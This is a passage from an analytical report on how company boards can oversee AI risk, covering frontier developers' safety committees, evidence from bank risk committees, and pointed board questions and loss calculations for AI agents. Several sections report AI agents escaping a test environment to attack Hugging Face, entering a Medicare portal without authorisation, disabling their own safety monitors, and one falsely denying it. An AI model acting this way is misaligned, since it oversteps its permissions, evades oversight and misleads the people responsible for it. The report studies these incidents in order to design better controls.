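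Disclosure is weak evidence of oversight, because a company can disclose oversight after a single briefing or oversee AI well without mentioning it in a filing. Better evidence would be that the board gets useful information and sometimes acts on it. Most respondents to NACD's 2025 survey reported a full-board discussion of AI, but only 6% reported that their board had set metrics for management to report. NACD later surveyed 192 people who serve on or support public company boards, and its *Survey Analysis* (2026) again describes a gap between how boards discuss risk and the information they need.

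Boards may also be focusing on one kind of AI risk. The *NACD Quarterly Survey* (Sikora, 2026) found in June 2026 that directors' attention to AI centred on cybersecurity, after Anthropic announced a model that was unusually good at finding security flaws. This response was reasonable, but a board that follows the news will tend to miss failures that have not yet happened to anyone.

### How frontier developers arrange it

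*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored each developer on whether a board-level risk committee oversees its AI risks. OpenAI and the South Korean company Naver scored 90%, Anthropic scored 25%, and the other nine scored 10% or less. The scores measure written commitments, so they don't reflect oversight that a company hasn't described or show whether it follows its own policy.

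OpenAI has the most formal arrangement. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls the company that builds and sells the models, and the Foundation's board has a Safety and Security Committee. The committee kept its powers through a 2025 restructuring because the attorneys general of Delaware and California insisted on it. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the committee can require safety measures, including halting a model's release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only its mission of making advanced AI benefit humanity, not shareholders' financial interests.

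OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) adds an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but not the company's. He can attend all the company's board meetings and receives the same information as its directors. These terms cover most of what a good charter needs. The power to overrule the thresholds is especially useful because thresholds cover only dangers that people have thought to measure.

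Some evidence also suggests that the committee uses its powers. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that opposed the restructuring, quotes Kolter's court testimony that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, and that its requests for more information had caused delays on many other occasions. Kolter also testified that nobody had pushed back.

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. In May, staff had noticed AI agents exchanging messages but had not understood what it meant. In late June, responders linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping the tests "was not required". Nothing public shows whether the committee heard about any of this before the attack. Not For Private Gain points out that the committee's members are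 part-time, and found no public evidence of staff dedicated to supporting them.

The models had not been released, so a power to halt releases could not by itself have prevented the attack. The committee can also require other safety measures and oversees how OpenAI develops its models, so it could presumably have stopped the tests, but only if it had known about them. Any developer's charter should therefore mention testing and internal use, and require staff to tell the committee when a model breaks out of its limits, even if the breach looks minor.

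Fear of speaking up could make that harder. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the committee and two other OpenAI bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that their dismissal from OpenAI's safety staff left former colleagues afraid to raise concerns. They acknowledge that there are other versions of events, and they have a stake in the dispute. If they are right about the fear, the committee could learn less than before, even with all its formal powers intact.

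In September 2026 Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board and the committee. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he will also be a non-voting observer on the company's board. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. He advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will stay out of OpenAI matters and all model evaluations. He gives the committee another member with deep technical knowledge. He is also the second director who sits only on the Foundation's board. OpenAI had promised Delaware that it would appoint a second such director within a year of the restructuring.

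Christiano (2026) writes in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that there is a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic loss of control over AI in the very near term, and that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. New directors rarely say this publicly, and it is useful that one has, because a director who already thinks the risk is too high is less likely to accept a reassuring answer. But one director cannot read everything, and dedicated staff would probably add as much as another expert.

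Anthropic relies more on who chooses its directors. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust is a separate body whose members have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic designed the Trust to elect a growing share of the board, and eventually a majority, while shareholders elect the rest. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) listed six directors, including its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its president, Daniela Amodei. The frameworks review gave Anthropic 75% for having an oversight body outside the board, and ten of the other developers scored zero. Under the policy the review scored, the Trust received the company's safety reports, and management consulted it on changes to the policy.

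The Trust's main power is choosing directors. It can choose people who take safety seriously, and they can replace the chief executive, but this would take far longer than an ordinary decision to release a model. The review gave Anthropic a low score for board oversight because the policy named no risk committee, although the full board received the safety reports. Anthropic has since removed its commitment to pause development unilaterally and published its reasons, which makes it more important to know which directors can order a pause.

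Google DeepMind's framework refers only to "appropriate corporate governance bodies" without naming them. Meta's framework describes decisions by a group of senior managers. Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, are S&P 500 companies and therefore have audit committees, but the review found little in either framework that connects AI risk to the board. Under the White House accord, all four companies now need an independent board committee for this work.

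### Whether structure affects extreme losses

The best evidence on whether companies with better risk committees suffer fewer severe failures comes from banks, because many of them came close to ruin at the same time. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2013) built an index of the strength of risk management at about 70 large US bank holding companies. It covered whether a bank had a chief risk officer, how senior and well paid that officer was, and how experienced and active the bank's risk committee was. Banks that scored higher before the 2008 financial crisis had lower tail risk, fewer bad loans and better returns during it. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year was also associated with lower tail risk in the next.

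The measure of tail risk was a bank's average share-price fall on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. This covers about 13 days every year, so the measure describes bad days much more than ruin. The crisis results are closer to a test of ruin, but the crisis was a single event that hit all the banks together.

Causation is also uncertain. A cautious bank might both appoint a powerful risk officer and avoid dangerous mortgages, so its lower risk may not be due to the officer. Ellul and Yerramilli partly addressed this by comparing each bank with itself over time, which removes any constant differences between banks. This does not rule out a bank becoming more cautious and strengthening its risk team in the same year. If banks instead hire strong risk officers because they are taking more risk, the study would understate the benefit.

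Reporting lines may matter more than committees. *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) found that banks did better in the crisis if their chief risk officer reported to the board rather than to the chief executive. Standard measures of good governance were mostly unrelated or negatively related to banks' performance in the crisis.

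The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 provided a better test of committees because it required bank holding companies above a certain size to have a board risk committee, including those that had not chosen one. In *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?*, Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues (2021) found that setting one up did not reduce a bank's risk on average. They argue that the committees can still be valuable because a board wants the right amount of risk, which may not be the least. That seems fair for ordinary lending, but it does little to reassure a board that wants to reduce its chance of ruin. However, an average across banks could hide an effect on the rarest losses.

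Higgs, Pinsker and colleagues (2016) found in *The Relationship between Board-Level Technology Committees and Reported Security Breaches* that companies with a technology committee were more likely to report a breach in a given year. The committees are unlikely to have caused the breaches. Companies may create them after an attack or because they expect one, and a new committee may also uncover breaches that would otherwise have gone unreported. The link came mainly from young committees and weakened as they became established, which fits all these explanations. A rise in reported AI incidents after a board sets up a committee may therefore be a good sign.

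Better studies of AI committees will not soon show whether the committees reduce severe failures. Suppose a committee halved a company's annual chance of a severe failure from 1% to 0.5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher would need data from about 4,700 company-years with the committee and as many without. The 12 developers in the frameworks review would take nearly 800 years to provide that much data.

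Boards will have to choose a structure on weaker evidence, and the bank studies suggest putting more effort into the risk officer than into the committee's title. A committee learns most of what it knows from risk officers, and one who reports to the board can tell it bad news that the chief executive would prefer to delay. Eight of the 12 frontier developers scored zero on whether their frameworks include an executive risk officer. Only Anthropic scored well, but the reviewers could not tell whether its officer was meant to make the decisions or challenge them.

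## Writing questions that management can answer with evidence

A committee with a clear charter and a risk officer who reports to it still has to decide what to ask. Directors' associations and accounting firms publish lists of questions about AI, and a busy committee may well adopt one unchanged. These lists are good for starting a conversation but much less useful for finding out how much damage a system could do.

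### Four published lists

Touhill's *Discussion Guide for Board Decisions on AI* (2026), published through the US directors' association NACD, has 25 questions. Two are repeats, and nearly half come under the heading of AI risks and cybersecurity. EY's *How boards can lead in a world remade by AI* ends with eight broader questions, mostly about strategy, talent and the board's own work. *A Director's Guide to AI Governance* (2026), which the Australian Institute of Company Directors (AICD) wrote with a research institute at the University of Technology Sydney, pairs 16 questions with 16 "red flags". The UK Institute of Directors' *AI Governance in the Boardroom* (2025) has the longest list, with 94 questions.

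In the table, a question counts towards the last row if it asks how much harm a system could do at its worst.

| | Touhill | EY | AICD | Institute of Directors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 25 | 8 | 16 | 94 |
| Answerable with yes or no | 10 | 3 | 13 | 88 |
| Inventory of AI | Unauthorised tools | None | General use across the company | Live inventory, including suppliers' tools |
| Ownership | Data only | None | One accountable role | A director or committee |
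| Data | Location, security and access | None | Volume, quality and governance | Sources, quality, bias and logs |
| Performance | Measures of success | Testing for errors and bias | Progress and return on investment | Measures of success, limits for unreliable systems |
| Incidents | Backup plan if a system fails | None | None | Reporting, pausing and removal |
| Law | Regulation and insurance | Responsibility for errors | Legal duties and privacy | UK and EU rules, privacy |
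| Worst credible outcome | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

None of the 143 questions is about the worst credible outcome. Touhill comes closest, with one question about the plan and business impact if an AI system fails and another about whether insurance covers harm outside the company. The Institute of Directors invites readers to imagine a long loss of power or infrastructure, but only in its introduction. In its question on risk appetite, EY instead encourages boards to give more weight to the upside of bold AI investments.

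The omission is understandable, because these lists are meant for companies of every size, and a board has to know which AI systems the company has before it can ask what the most dangerous one could do. Still, the distributor's directors could get satisfactory answers to all 143 questions without learning that the company's payment system could send out $300 million overnight.

Some parts of the lists are worth borrowing. Touhill ends five questions by asking how the company tests the thing in question, which is a good practice for any question. AICD lists red flags that help directors recognize a bad answer, such as uncertainty about who is responsible for AI governance. However, none of the questions comes with an action the board has agreed to take after a bad answer.

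The sources disagree about whether it is a bad sign when a manager can't answer immediately. AICD's *AI governance for directors* quotes the view that having "to get back to you" is a red flag, because it suggests that the business isn't leading its own use of AI. EY lists questions that management can't immediately answer among its signs of a successful board. Both views seem right for different questions. The distributor's treasurer should know offhand who owns the payment system, but hardly anyone could say how much it could lose in a night without checking, so an instant answer is probably a guess. A board could reasonably accept "I don't know yet" once, if the manager gives a date for the answer.

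### Rewriting a question about human oversight

Almost any company could truthfully answer yes to the question "Do we have human oversight of high-risk AI?" The Institute of Directors' list includes nearly the same question, asking whether a "human-in-the-loop process" exists for high-stakes systems.

Suppose a clerk at the distributor reviews the payments that the AI system marks as unusual. This is human oversight in the ordinary sense, but the system marks about 240 payments a day, so in an eight-hour day the clerk has two minutes for each. The clerk also sees only the payments the system marks. If a fault stopped it from marking any, the clerk could mistake this for a quiet day.

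The question improves as it gets closer to something that a person could go and check.

| Version | What a reassuring answer leaves open |
|---|---|
| Do we have human oversight of high-risk AI? | What "oversight" and "high-risk" mean |
| Which of our AI systems can pay money, sign contracts or change customer records without a person's approval? | Whether the checks on those systems work |
| How many of the payment system's proposals did the clerk reject last quarter? | Whether a low number reflects an accurate system or an inattentive clerk |
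| Of the 60 false invoices that internal audit fed into the system last quarter, how many did a person stop before payment? | Whether a real thief would be more skilful than internal audit |

The last version still needs a named person to answer it, evidence, a threshold and a consequence. The company's financial controller answers it, and the evidence is internal audit's own record of each false invoice and who stopped it. Internal audit controls the bank accounts on the invoices, so the company loses nothing if one is paid. If people stop fewer than 54 of the 60 false invoices, or if nobody runs the test, a second person approves every payment above $5,000 from the next working day, and the controller explains the result to the committee within two weeks.

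The threshold of 54 is a judgement, and a board might set it higher if one missed invoice could be very expensive. How internal audit designs the test probably matters more. At least half of the false invoices should look ordinary, with nothing that would lead the AI system to mark them for review. If the clerk never sees those, the company will fail its own test in the first quarter, and the directors will learn that the clerk can catch a false invoice only if the system marks it.

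A question like this covers one system and takes staff time every quarter, so a company with 40 AI systems couldn't ask it about all of them. The board can use the second version in the table to get a list of the systems that can take serious actions without approval, then ask the harder question about the few that could do the most damage.

### Rewriting a question about the largest loss

Touhill's question about the business impact of a failed AI system is a reasonable place to start, but most managers will probably take "fails" to mean "stops working". The treasurer might reply that staff would process invoices by hand for a few days, with some overtime. That answer leaves out the more expensive failure, in which the system keeps running and pays the wrong people. In McKinsey's *The board's role in managing emerging AI risks*, partner Rich Isenberg similarly says that many technology teams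 are used to treating a system as healthy if it is up and operating.

The treasurer's question is about the most money the invoice system could send to the wrong accounts before a person stopped it, so the answer about overtime wouldn't address it. The answer has to be a dollar figure, which directors can compare with their own limit. Isenberg says that fewer than a quarter of boards look at cybersecurity metrics related to business impact, so many directors may not be used to seeing such a figure.

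Even so, the treasurer could arrive at a reassuring figure by an honest mistake. The largest possible loss is how fast the system can pay multiplied by how long it takes someone to stop it, up to the total amount of money it can access.

Suppose the distributor pays out $3 million on a typical day, staff check the accounts every morning at 8 a.m., and the bank accepts up to $25 million an hour. A faulty or hijacked system could send out all $300 million of the company's cash and credit in 12 hours. If the fault began at 6 p.m., the money would be gone by 6 a.m., two hours before anyone looked. A treasurer who considered only the system's normal speed might put the maximum loss at about $3 million, which is 100 times too low.

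To keep any single fault below the board's $20 million limit, the bank could refuse more than $15 million a day. This cap would have to apply to any 24-hour period, because if the bank reset its count at midnight, a fault that began at 11 p.m. could use up one day's allowance and then the next day's before 8 a.m., for a total of $30 million. A drill held only in office hours would never reveal this problem.

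The evidence should therefore include all three figures, each with a source other than the treasurer. The bank can confirm the cap and the money within reach, and internal audit can time how long staff take to halt payments, including at night. The company can then answer Touhill's insurance question much more easily, because it can ask its insurer how much of a specific loss the policy would cover.

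The board also needs a rule for which outcomes count as credible. If managers decide case by case, they can exclude the worst outcome by calling it unrealistic, perhaps sincerely. A simple rule is that an outcome is credible if the system's permissions allow it, however unlikely it seems. The board can consider likelihood later, when it rates the risk.

This rule works well for payments, where someone can add up what a system can do. It works less well for developers of frontier models, because they can't list everything a model might help an attacker do. The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face also went beyond what their testers had meant to allow. A developer's board could instead ask for the worst harm its own tests have shown to be possible. The answer would be a minimum, since the tests may have missed something worse.

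### How questions fail

Questions that managers can answer with yes or no usually get a yes. Of the 94 questions in the Institute of Directors' list, 88 take this form. The list's introduction has advice for directors who answer "yes" and for those who answer "we're not sure", but none for those who answer "no". It's better to ask how many, how much or when. "When did we last switch the payment system off, and how long did it take?" is harder to answer with a bluff than "Can we switch it off?" A number can still be a guess, though, and it may look more reliable than it is. Some yes-or-no questions are also good, such as whether internal audit watched a drill, because someone can check the answer.

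Many questions require people to judge their own work, as when managers report on the strength of their own controls. PwC's *Board effectiveness* (2026), a survey of 520 executives conducted with The Conference Board, shows how much this might matter. Of the executives who sat on their company's board, 95% rated it good or excellent, compared with 26% of those who attended only some of its meetings. The first group was rating itself, but its closer contact with the board may also have given it a more nuanced view, as PwC suggests.

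As a remedy, the board can have someone else produce the evidence, or ask the treasurer and the risk officer the same question separately and compare their answers. The person in charge should still answer, because they usually know the most. Neither remedy is complete, since an outsider may not know where to look, and two people who agree may have read the same report.

Averages and percentages can be accurate and still leave out the case that matters most. *The Board's AI Moment* (2026), from the consulting firm Protiviti, recommends that boards track the percentage of major AI projects that have had a formal risk review. If 98% of 50 projects have had one, the remaining project could be the payment system. The distributor's 1,000 mistaken payments a year cost $300 on average. Each might have cost about that much, or 999 might have cost about $120 each and one about $180,000. The second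 pattern is much more worrying, because something let a large mistaken payment through.

To avoid this, a board can ask for the largest single error, the worst day and the projects that missed their review. These answers are more useful than an average, but they cover only what has already happened. The largest error in five quiet years may be a tiny fraction of the largest possible one, so the board also needs to ask the question about permissions and speed.

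Managers who face the same list every quarter learn to satisfy it, often without dishonesty, by preparing what it mentions and spending less time on everything else. Long lists probably make this worse. At two minutes a question, the Institute of Directors' list would take more than three hours, which could be more than an audit committee spends on AI in a year. In practice, staff would have to fill in the answers beforehand.

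Some evidence suggests that shorter forms get better answers. AICD says the software company Atlassian simplified a form that its teams complete before they deploy AI. Long, complex forms had discouraged staff, and teams were more likely to complete a shorter one accurately. This is a company's account of its own staff form, so it is only limited evidence about questions from boards.

A board could keep to five or six questions with fixed wording and let internal audit choose the date and method of each test, so that managers can't rehearse one scenario. It could also leave time for a question that management hasn't seen. For example, after a faulty software update at another company caused a global outage in 2024, Guy Gecht, a technology company director on McKinsey's panel, asked fellow directors on two boards how to avoid the same thing, which led to a review of their crisis plans. But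 a surprise test on live payments could disrupt suppliers, so a few people have to know about it in advance. Directors also can't compare the answer to a new question with last quarter's, and managers who feel ambushed may become more guarded.

Finally, a question's wording can outlast the technology it describes. The Institute of Directors' list derives from a framework published in February 2020, before ChatGPT existed. The visible headings in the institute's *AI in the Boardroom* (2023) are nearly the same as the 2025 headings. These headings have lasted because they are general, but general questions tend to get general answers. More specific guidance dates faster. AICD published its first guide in 2024 and replaced it two years later, and UTS's *Navigating AI governance* links the update to rapid advances in the technology, including AI agents.

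The most durable wording describes what a system can do. "Software that can move money without a person's approval" will still cover next year's products, whereas a question about chatbots would miss an agent that pays invoices. The committee can also set an expiry date for each question, when it must either renew the question or rewrite it. Answers to a rewritten question can't be compared directly with those from earlier quarters, so it makes sense to ask both the old and new versions for a while. Even with good wording, someone has to notice that a new product can do what the question describes, which is harder when suppliers add AI features to software the company already owns.

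### Whether fixed lists change results

Nobody seems to have tested whether a fixed list of questions helps a board prevent AI failures. The closest survey evidence is about profits. Protiviti surveyed 772 directors and executives in late 2025 and found that 63% of organisations reporting high returns from AI had it on the agenda of every board meeting, compared with 13% of those reporting low returns. Protiviti recommends that boards make AI a standing agenda item.

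Protiviti's *Only 26% of Directors Discuss AI at Every Board Meeting* says that board engagement "strongly correlates" with returns, but the survey can show only a correlation. Boards may discuss AI more often because it is already making money. The type of company matters too, since 55% of technology, media and telecommunications boards discuss AI at every meeting, and many of those companies probably have more profitable uses for it. The same people reported how often their boards discuss AI and rated the returns, and only 18% of them, or about 140, rated the returns as high. High returns are also not evidence of safety, since the distributor's payment system could save money every year until it fails.

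Surgery offers much better evidence about fixed lists. In 2008 the World Health Organization introduced a 19-item checklist that surgical teams read aloud before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. The items include the patient's identity, the site of the operation and whether the patient has received antibiotics. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) compared results before and after eight hospitals in eight countries adopted the checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) did the same for 101 hospitals.

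| | Haynes and colleagues | Urbach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Operations studied | About 7,700 | About 216,000 |
| Deaths, before and after | 1.5% and 0.8% | 0.71% and 0.65% |
| Complications, before and after | 11.0% and 7.0% | 3.86% and 3.82% |
| Statistically significant | Yes, for both | No, for either |

Given the Ontario study's margin of error, the checklist could have cut the odds of death by up to about 20%, but the result rules out anything like the near-halving in the first study.

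The first study's design may explain part of the difference. The study had no comparison group, so other improvements at the eight hospitals could have contributed to the fall in deaths, and staff knew researchers were watching them. Ontario's patients were also less likely to die to begin with, which left less room for improvement. In the first study's four higher-income hospitals, the death rate fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, which was not statistically significant either.

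The other explanation is that staff used the list differently. The eight hospitals had local teams to introduce it and train staff. Ontario's government made hospitals publish how often they used a checklist, and they reported nearly perfect compliance. In an editorial published alongside the Ontario study, the surgeon Lucian Leape argued that many teams had probably not really been using it. In a later trial, Haugen and colleagues (2015) randomised the order in which surgical specialties at two Norwegian hospitals adopted the checklist, and complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. The checklist probably helps much more when teams use it to check their work and talk to each other than when staff fill it in because they have to.

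Ontario's compliance figures revealed almost nothing about what happened in the operating room, and a board learns equally little from a report that management has answered every question. Two of the three rounds of surgical checks come before the first cut, when anyone in the room can still stop the operation. Boards can likewise require answers before a system gains new authority, as the distributor's charter does.

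Other features of the surgical checklist don't apply to boards. A nurse can see within seconds whether a patient has had antibiotics, but directors read about a drill weeks later in someone else's report. Surgeons also repeat similar operations thousands of times, so researchers can measure whether a list works and improve it, though only for fairly common harms. If a particular mistake happened once in 100,000 operations, the Ontario study would have included about one case before the checklist and one after, far too few to show any effect. The surgical evidence therefore supports fixed lists for frequent errors with known remedies, such as the distributor's duplicate payments, but it is almost no help in judging whether they would prevent a failure as rare as the $300 million one.

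## Adapting the questions to AI agents

A chatbot's bad advice does no harm until a buyer follows it, whereas an AI agent can place the order itself. Suppose the distributor adds an agent that monitors stock in its warehouses and orders more from suppliers. It can place orders of up to $100,000 without approval. The treasurer's quarterly question about runaway payments would not cover this agent, because an order commits the company to pay later but moves no money on the day.

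The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), distinguishes the range of actions an agent can take from how much it decides for itself. Directors could easily confuse the two. The range of actions depends on the agent's tools and permissions, while how much it decides for itself depends on its instructions and on how closely people are involved. The ordering agent has a narrow range of actions but a lot of freedom within it.

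The table lists a question for each main way agents differ from systems that only advise. The board would still have to name a person to answer each question and set a trigger.

| What changes | Question for management | Evidence | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent holds permissions | Which agents can act without approval, what can each one reach, and who owns it? | A list built from login and access records, plus internal audit's search for agents missing from it | An agent uses an employee's login, or its owner has left the company |
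| It works faster than people review | How much harm could each agent do before someone stopped it? | A timed drill, including one at a weekend | The time to detection is an estimate |
| It chains small steps together | Where could a wrong figure pass from one step to the next without a check? | A test in which internal audit plants a wrong figure and follows it to the end | Staff have only tested each step separately |
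| It may treat an instruction as wider permission than the user meant | Which limits would hold if the agent ignored its instructions? | A record of attempts to make the agent do forbidden things | Management's answer quotes the instructions |
| It shares a model with many other users | Which of our systems, backups and checks would fail together? | The model behind each one, with suppliers' written confirmation | Nobody knows which model a supplier uses |

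### Agents and their permissions

Listing the company's AI agents comes first, because the board can't ask about agents nobody knows about. Raj Sharma of EY argues in Fortune (2026) that most companies know how many people can access their financial systems, but few know how many AI agents can.

EY (2026) reported in September that companies' processes and controls were not keeping pace with their use of autonomous systems. *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey* (Neely, 2026) covered 202 senior decision-makers at US public companies worth more than $1 billion. Of these, 98% had a formal AI governance policy, but 26% said they could not detect unauthorised agents in their own systems. Of the 91% that were testing or using agents, about half had not updated their governance to cover them.

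Dataconomy describes a separate survey of 235 security chiefs, three-quarters of whom had found unauthorised AI tools running with access that nobody was monitoring. EY sells governance advice, and Saviynt, which helped produce the second survey, sells access-management software, so both benefit from alarming results. Even so, EY's 26% may be too low, since a company with undetected agents might well believe it could detect them.

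If managers compile the list by asking departments what they use, it will leave out whatever those departments have forgotten. SecurityInfoWatch's *As Agentic AI Scales, Enterprises Face Gaps in Detection and Control*, which covers research for another security vendor, describes abandoned pilots as a particular problem. An agent from a trial that ended in March could still have its permissions in November. Internal audit can instead start from the login records for the ordering and payment systems, but this works only if agents have their own logins. IMDA recommends giving each agent a unique identity, tied to a person or department, that a central system issues and tracks.

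Permissions also need checking in combination. Companies usually prevent one employee from both adding a new supplier and approving its invoices, because that person could pay an invented company. An agent might hold both permissions, or two agents might hold one each and pass work between them. Either way, each permission on the list would look harmless by itself. IMDA's rule of thumb, that people should not be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves, is sensible, but an agent working for the chief financial officer would still inherit a great deal of access.

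For the trigger, the distributor could remove any unlisted agent's access on the day internal audit finds the agent. If internal audit finds more than five unlisted agents in a quarter, the distributor could stop adding new agents until the committee has met.

### The largest harm before a stop

When an agent repeats one kind of action, the board can estimate the largest loss by multiplying three numbers:

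Loss = actions per minute × loss per action × minutes until someone detects the fault and stops the agent

Suppose a fault makes every stock figure read zero, and the distributor's agent starts reordering everything. It can place four orders a minute. An average order is worth $10,000, and cancelling it or reselling the goods costs about 15% of that, or $1,500, so the distributor loses about $6,000 a minute. But the agent's permissions allow orders of up to $100,000. At that size, the distributor would lose about $15,000 per order, or $60,000 a minute. Staff look at the orders at 8 a.m. on working days.

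| Time until someone stops the agent | Average orders | Largest permitted orders |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | $180,000 | $1.8 million |
| Overnight, 6 p.m. to 8 a.m. (840 minutes) | $5.0 million | $50.4 million |
| Weekend, 6 p.m. Friday to 8 a.m. Monday (3,720 minutes) | $22.3 million | $223.2 million |

With average orders, only the weekend fault exceeds the board's limit of $20 million. If the agent places the largest permitted orders, the loss passes that limit in about five and a half hours and would use up most of the company's $250 million of equity over a weekend. The agent would have ordered about $1.5 billion of goods by the end of the weekend. A board shouldn't count on suppliers to question the orders, even though some surely would, because others may use their own agents to accept them.

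The time to detection is the hardest of the three numbers to know. The other two are in the system's settings, but the time is a guess until someone measures it in a drill. It also varies the most, since the weekend in this example is 124 times as long as the half hour.

An alarm would shorten the time, but a cap on orders seems more dependable. The distributor normally spends about $3 million a day. If the ordering system limited the agent to $5 million of orders in any 24 hours, the agent could order at most $15 million of goods between Friday evening and Monday morning. The loss would be about $2.3 million, even if nobody noticed all weekend. IMDA describes a similar control at Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company with a payroll agent. Before each monthly run, the company declares a ceiling for the total bank transfer, and hardware outside the agent blocks anything beyond the limits.

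Speed alone is an old problem. In 2012, faulty trading software nearly destroyed the brokerage Knight Capital in under an hour. Agents add longer chains of different actions. IMDA gives the example of a made-up inventory figure that leads later steps to reorder too much or too little. At the distributor, one agent might order the goods, another might rent warehouse space for them, and a third might borrow money to pay for both. Each step would be correct given the one before. The loss per action should therefore include losses from the later actions it triggers. Staff are unlikely to discover these effects by testing each agent separately.

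The formula is much less useful when one action could be ruinous, such as deleting every customer record, because a limit of five a day would still allow the first. The board needs to know which of these actions nobody could reverse, and whether a person must approve each one.

Few boards seem to see figures like these. *AI agents are testing corporate governance* (Gibson, 2026) covers an IBM survey of more than 3,200 senior executives in Europe and the Middle East. Only 37% had a formal, board-reviewed figure for the financial risk from gaps in their AI governance.

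### Who may stop an agent mid-task

Stopping the ordering agent by mistake would delay some orders by an hour or two, while failing to stop it could cost millions. The distributor should therefore let many people stop it, including any buyer or warehouse manager on a night shift. Very few people should be able to restart it, such as the head of purchasing, who would first record what went wrong.

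Many companies have not settled this kind of responsibility. In the IBM survey, 98% of executives said their company had formally assigned responsibility for AI risk at board level. But when IBM asked who was accountable for harm caused by agents, only 17% gave the most common answer, the chief information or technology officer. A warehouse manager who doesn't know who is accountable for an agent will probably hesitate to switch it off.

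People may also choose not to stop an agent even when they know they can. OpenAI's responders made that choice in late June, when they saw no need to stop the tests that preceded the Hugging Face attack. Their judgement may have been reasonable given what they knew, but with a trigger agreed beforehand, they would not have had to make it. For example, a developer could pause a test whenever an agent may have reached a system outside the test, and resume only when someone can explain what happened. This would sometimes interrupt expensive work unnecessarily, which is a good reason for the board to agree to the cost in advance.

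A drill should also cover what happens after the stop. An agent halted halfway through a task may have sent orders to suppliers without entering them in the stock records, so it would order the same goods again when it restarted. Staff would have to do the agent's work while it is stopped. IMDA warns that people may forget how to run a process by hand once agents take it over. A manager who knows that staff may have forgotten might leave an agent running on the busiest day in December even though it is behaving suspiciously.

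IMDA suggests a useful default of refusing an agent permission to act when its human supervisors are unreachable.

### Instructions taken as wider permission

Two of OpenAI's agents disabled safety monitoring in early October while working on other tasks. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), one agent was repairing a testing system under an instruction not to send messages on the workplace chat app, and it switched off security alerts, which an employee given the same instruction would not normally do. The other removed its own monitor while copying code from another project. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) also reports that one of the agents later denied having weakened the monitoring.

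OpenAI said it did not yet have a satisfying explanation. The agents may have followed their instructions too eagerly, or they may have had some tendency to avoid monitoring. The difference matters less to a board deciding on controls than to researchers, because in either case an agent without permission to change its monitor can't remove it.

A director could have asked, "Can any agent change the systems that monitor it?" The true answer would have been yes at the start of October. It would probably have been yes earlier too, since OpenAI also knew of other agents that had started software without its monitoring, according to The Korea Times. The question is about a precondition, which an engineer can check in the access settings without predicting what an agent would do or why.

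The false denial also shows that an agent's own account is weak evidence that it followed the rules, though some managers will be tempted to use it in a board report. Logs that the agent can't edit are much better evidence. IMDA similarly prefers limits that the surrounding system enforces to limits written into an agent's instructions, and it advises companies to test them by attempting actions that should fail.

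### What boards could have known, and when

Fortune reported in October that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. Three episodes are documented well enough to ask what a director could have learned and when.

| Episode | Dates in 2026 | What a board could have learned by asking |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | May: staff notice agents exchanging messages. Late June: responders link suspicious activity to tests. 21 July: OpenAI discloses the attack. | By late June, that the tests were continuing despite the suspicious activity |
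| Medicare portal | 18 June: a model enters the portal. Mid-August: OpenAI discovers this. 10 September: OpenAI tells the Australian government. | In July, how far back staff had reviewed earlier tests. From mid-August, the breach itself |
| Weakened monitoring | 3 and 6 October: agents weaken monitoring. 20 October: OpenAI publishes the cases. | By the start of October, that agents could change their own monitoring |

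The Medicare case is the most useful for thinking about detection because OpenAI did not know about it for eight weeks. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) says that the company's models accessed Australian government websites without authorisation during internal training and evaluation. One was a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent accessed both public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent reached individual patient or client records, according to *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (EconoTimes, 2026).

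Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that draws on press reports and OpenAI's account, gives the fullest timeline. The government learned of the breach 84 days after it happened. It took about 58 days to detect the breach and another 26 to notify the government.

For the first 58 days, asking management to list known incidents would not have revealed the breach, because OpenAI discovered it only when it reviewed earlier training and evaluation activity after the Hugging Face attack. A better question would have been "If a model had entered someone else's system during a test last month, how would we know?" An honest answer at that time would probably have been that the company might not know, which is worrying but something a board could act on.

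OpenAI knew about the breach for 26 days before the government did. According to Bot Mutiny, the company had planned to finish investigating before giving agencies the full details, and now accepts that it should have told them its early findings sooner. White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that the company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later apologised to members of the Australian Parliament. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a serious incident to the state, although it isn't clear that this breach would have counted as one.

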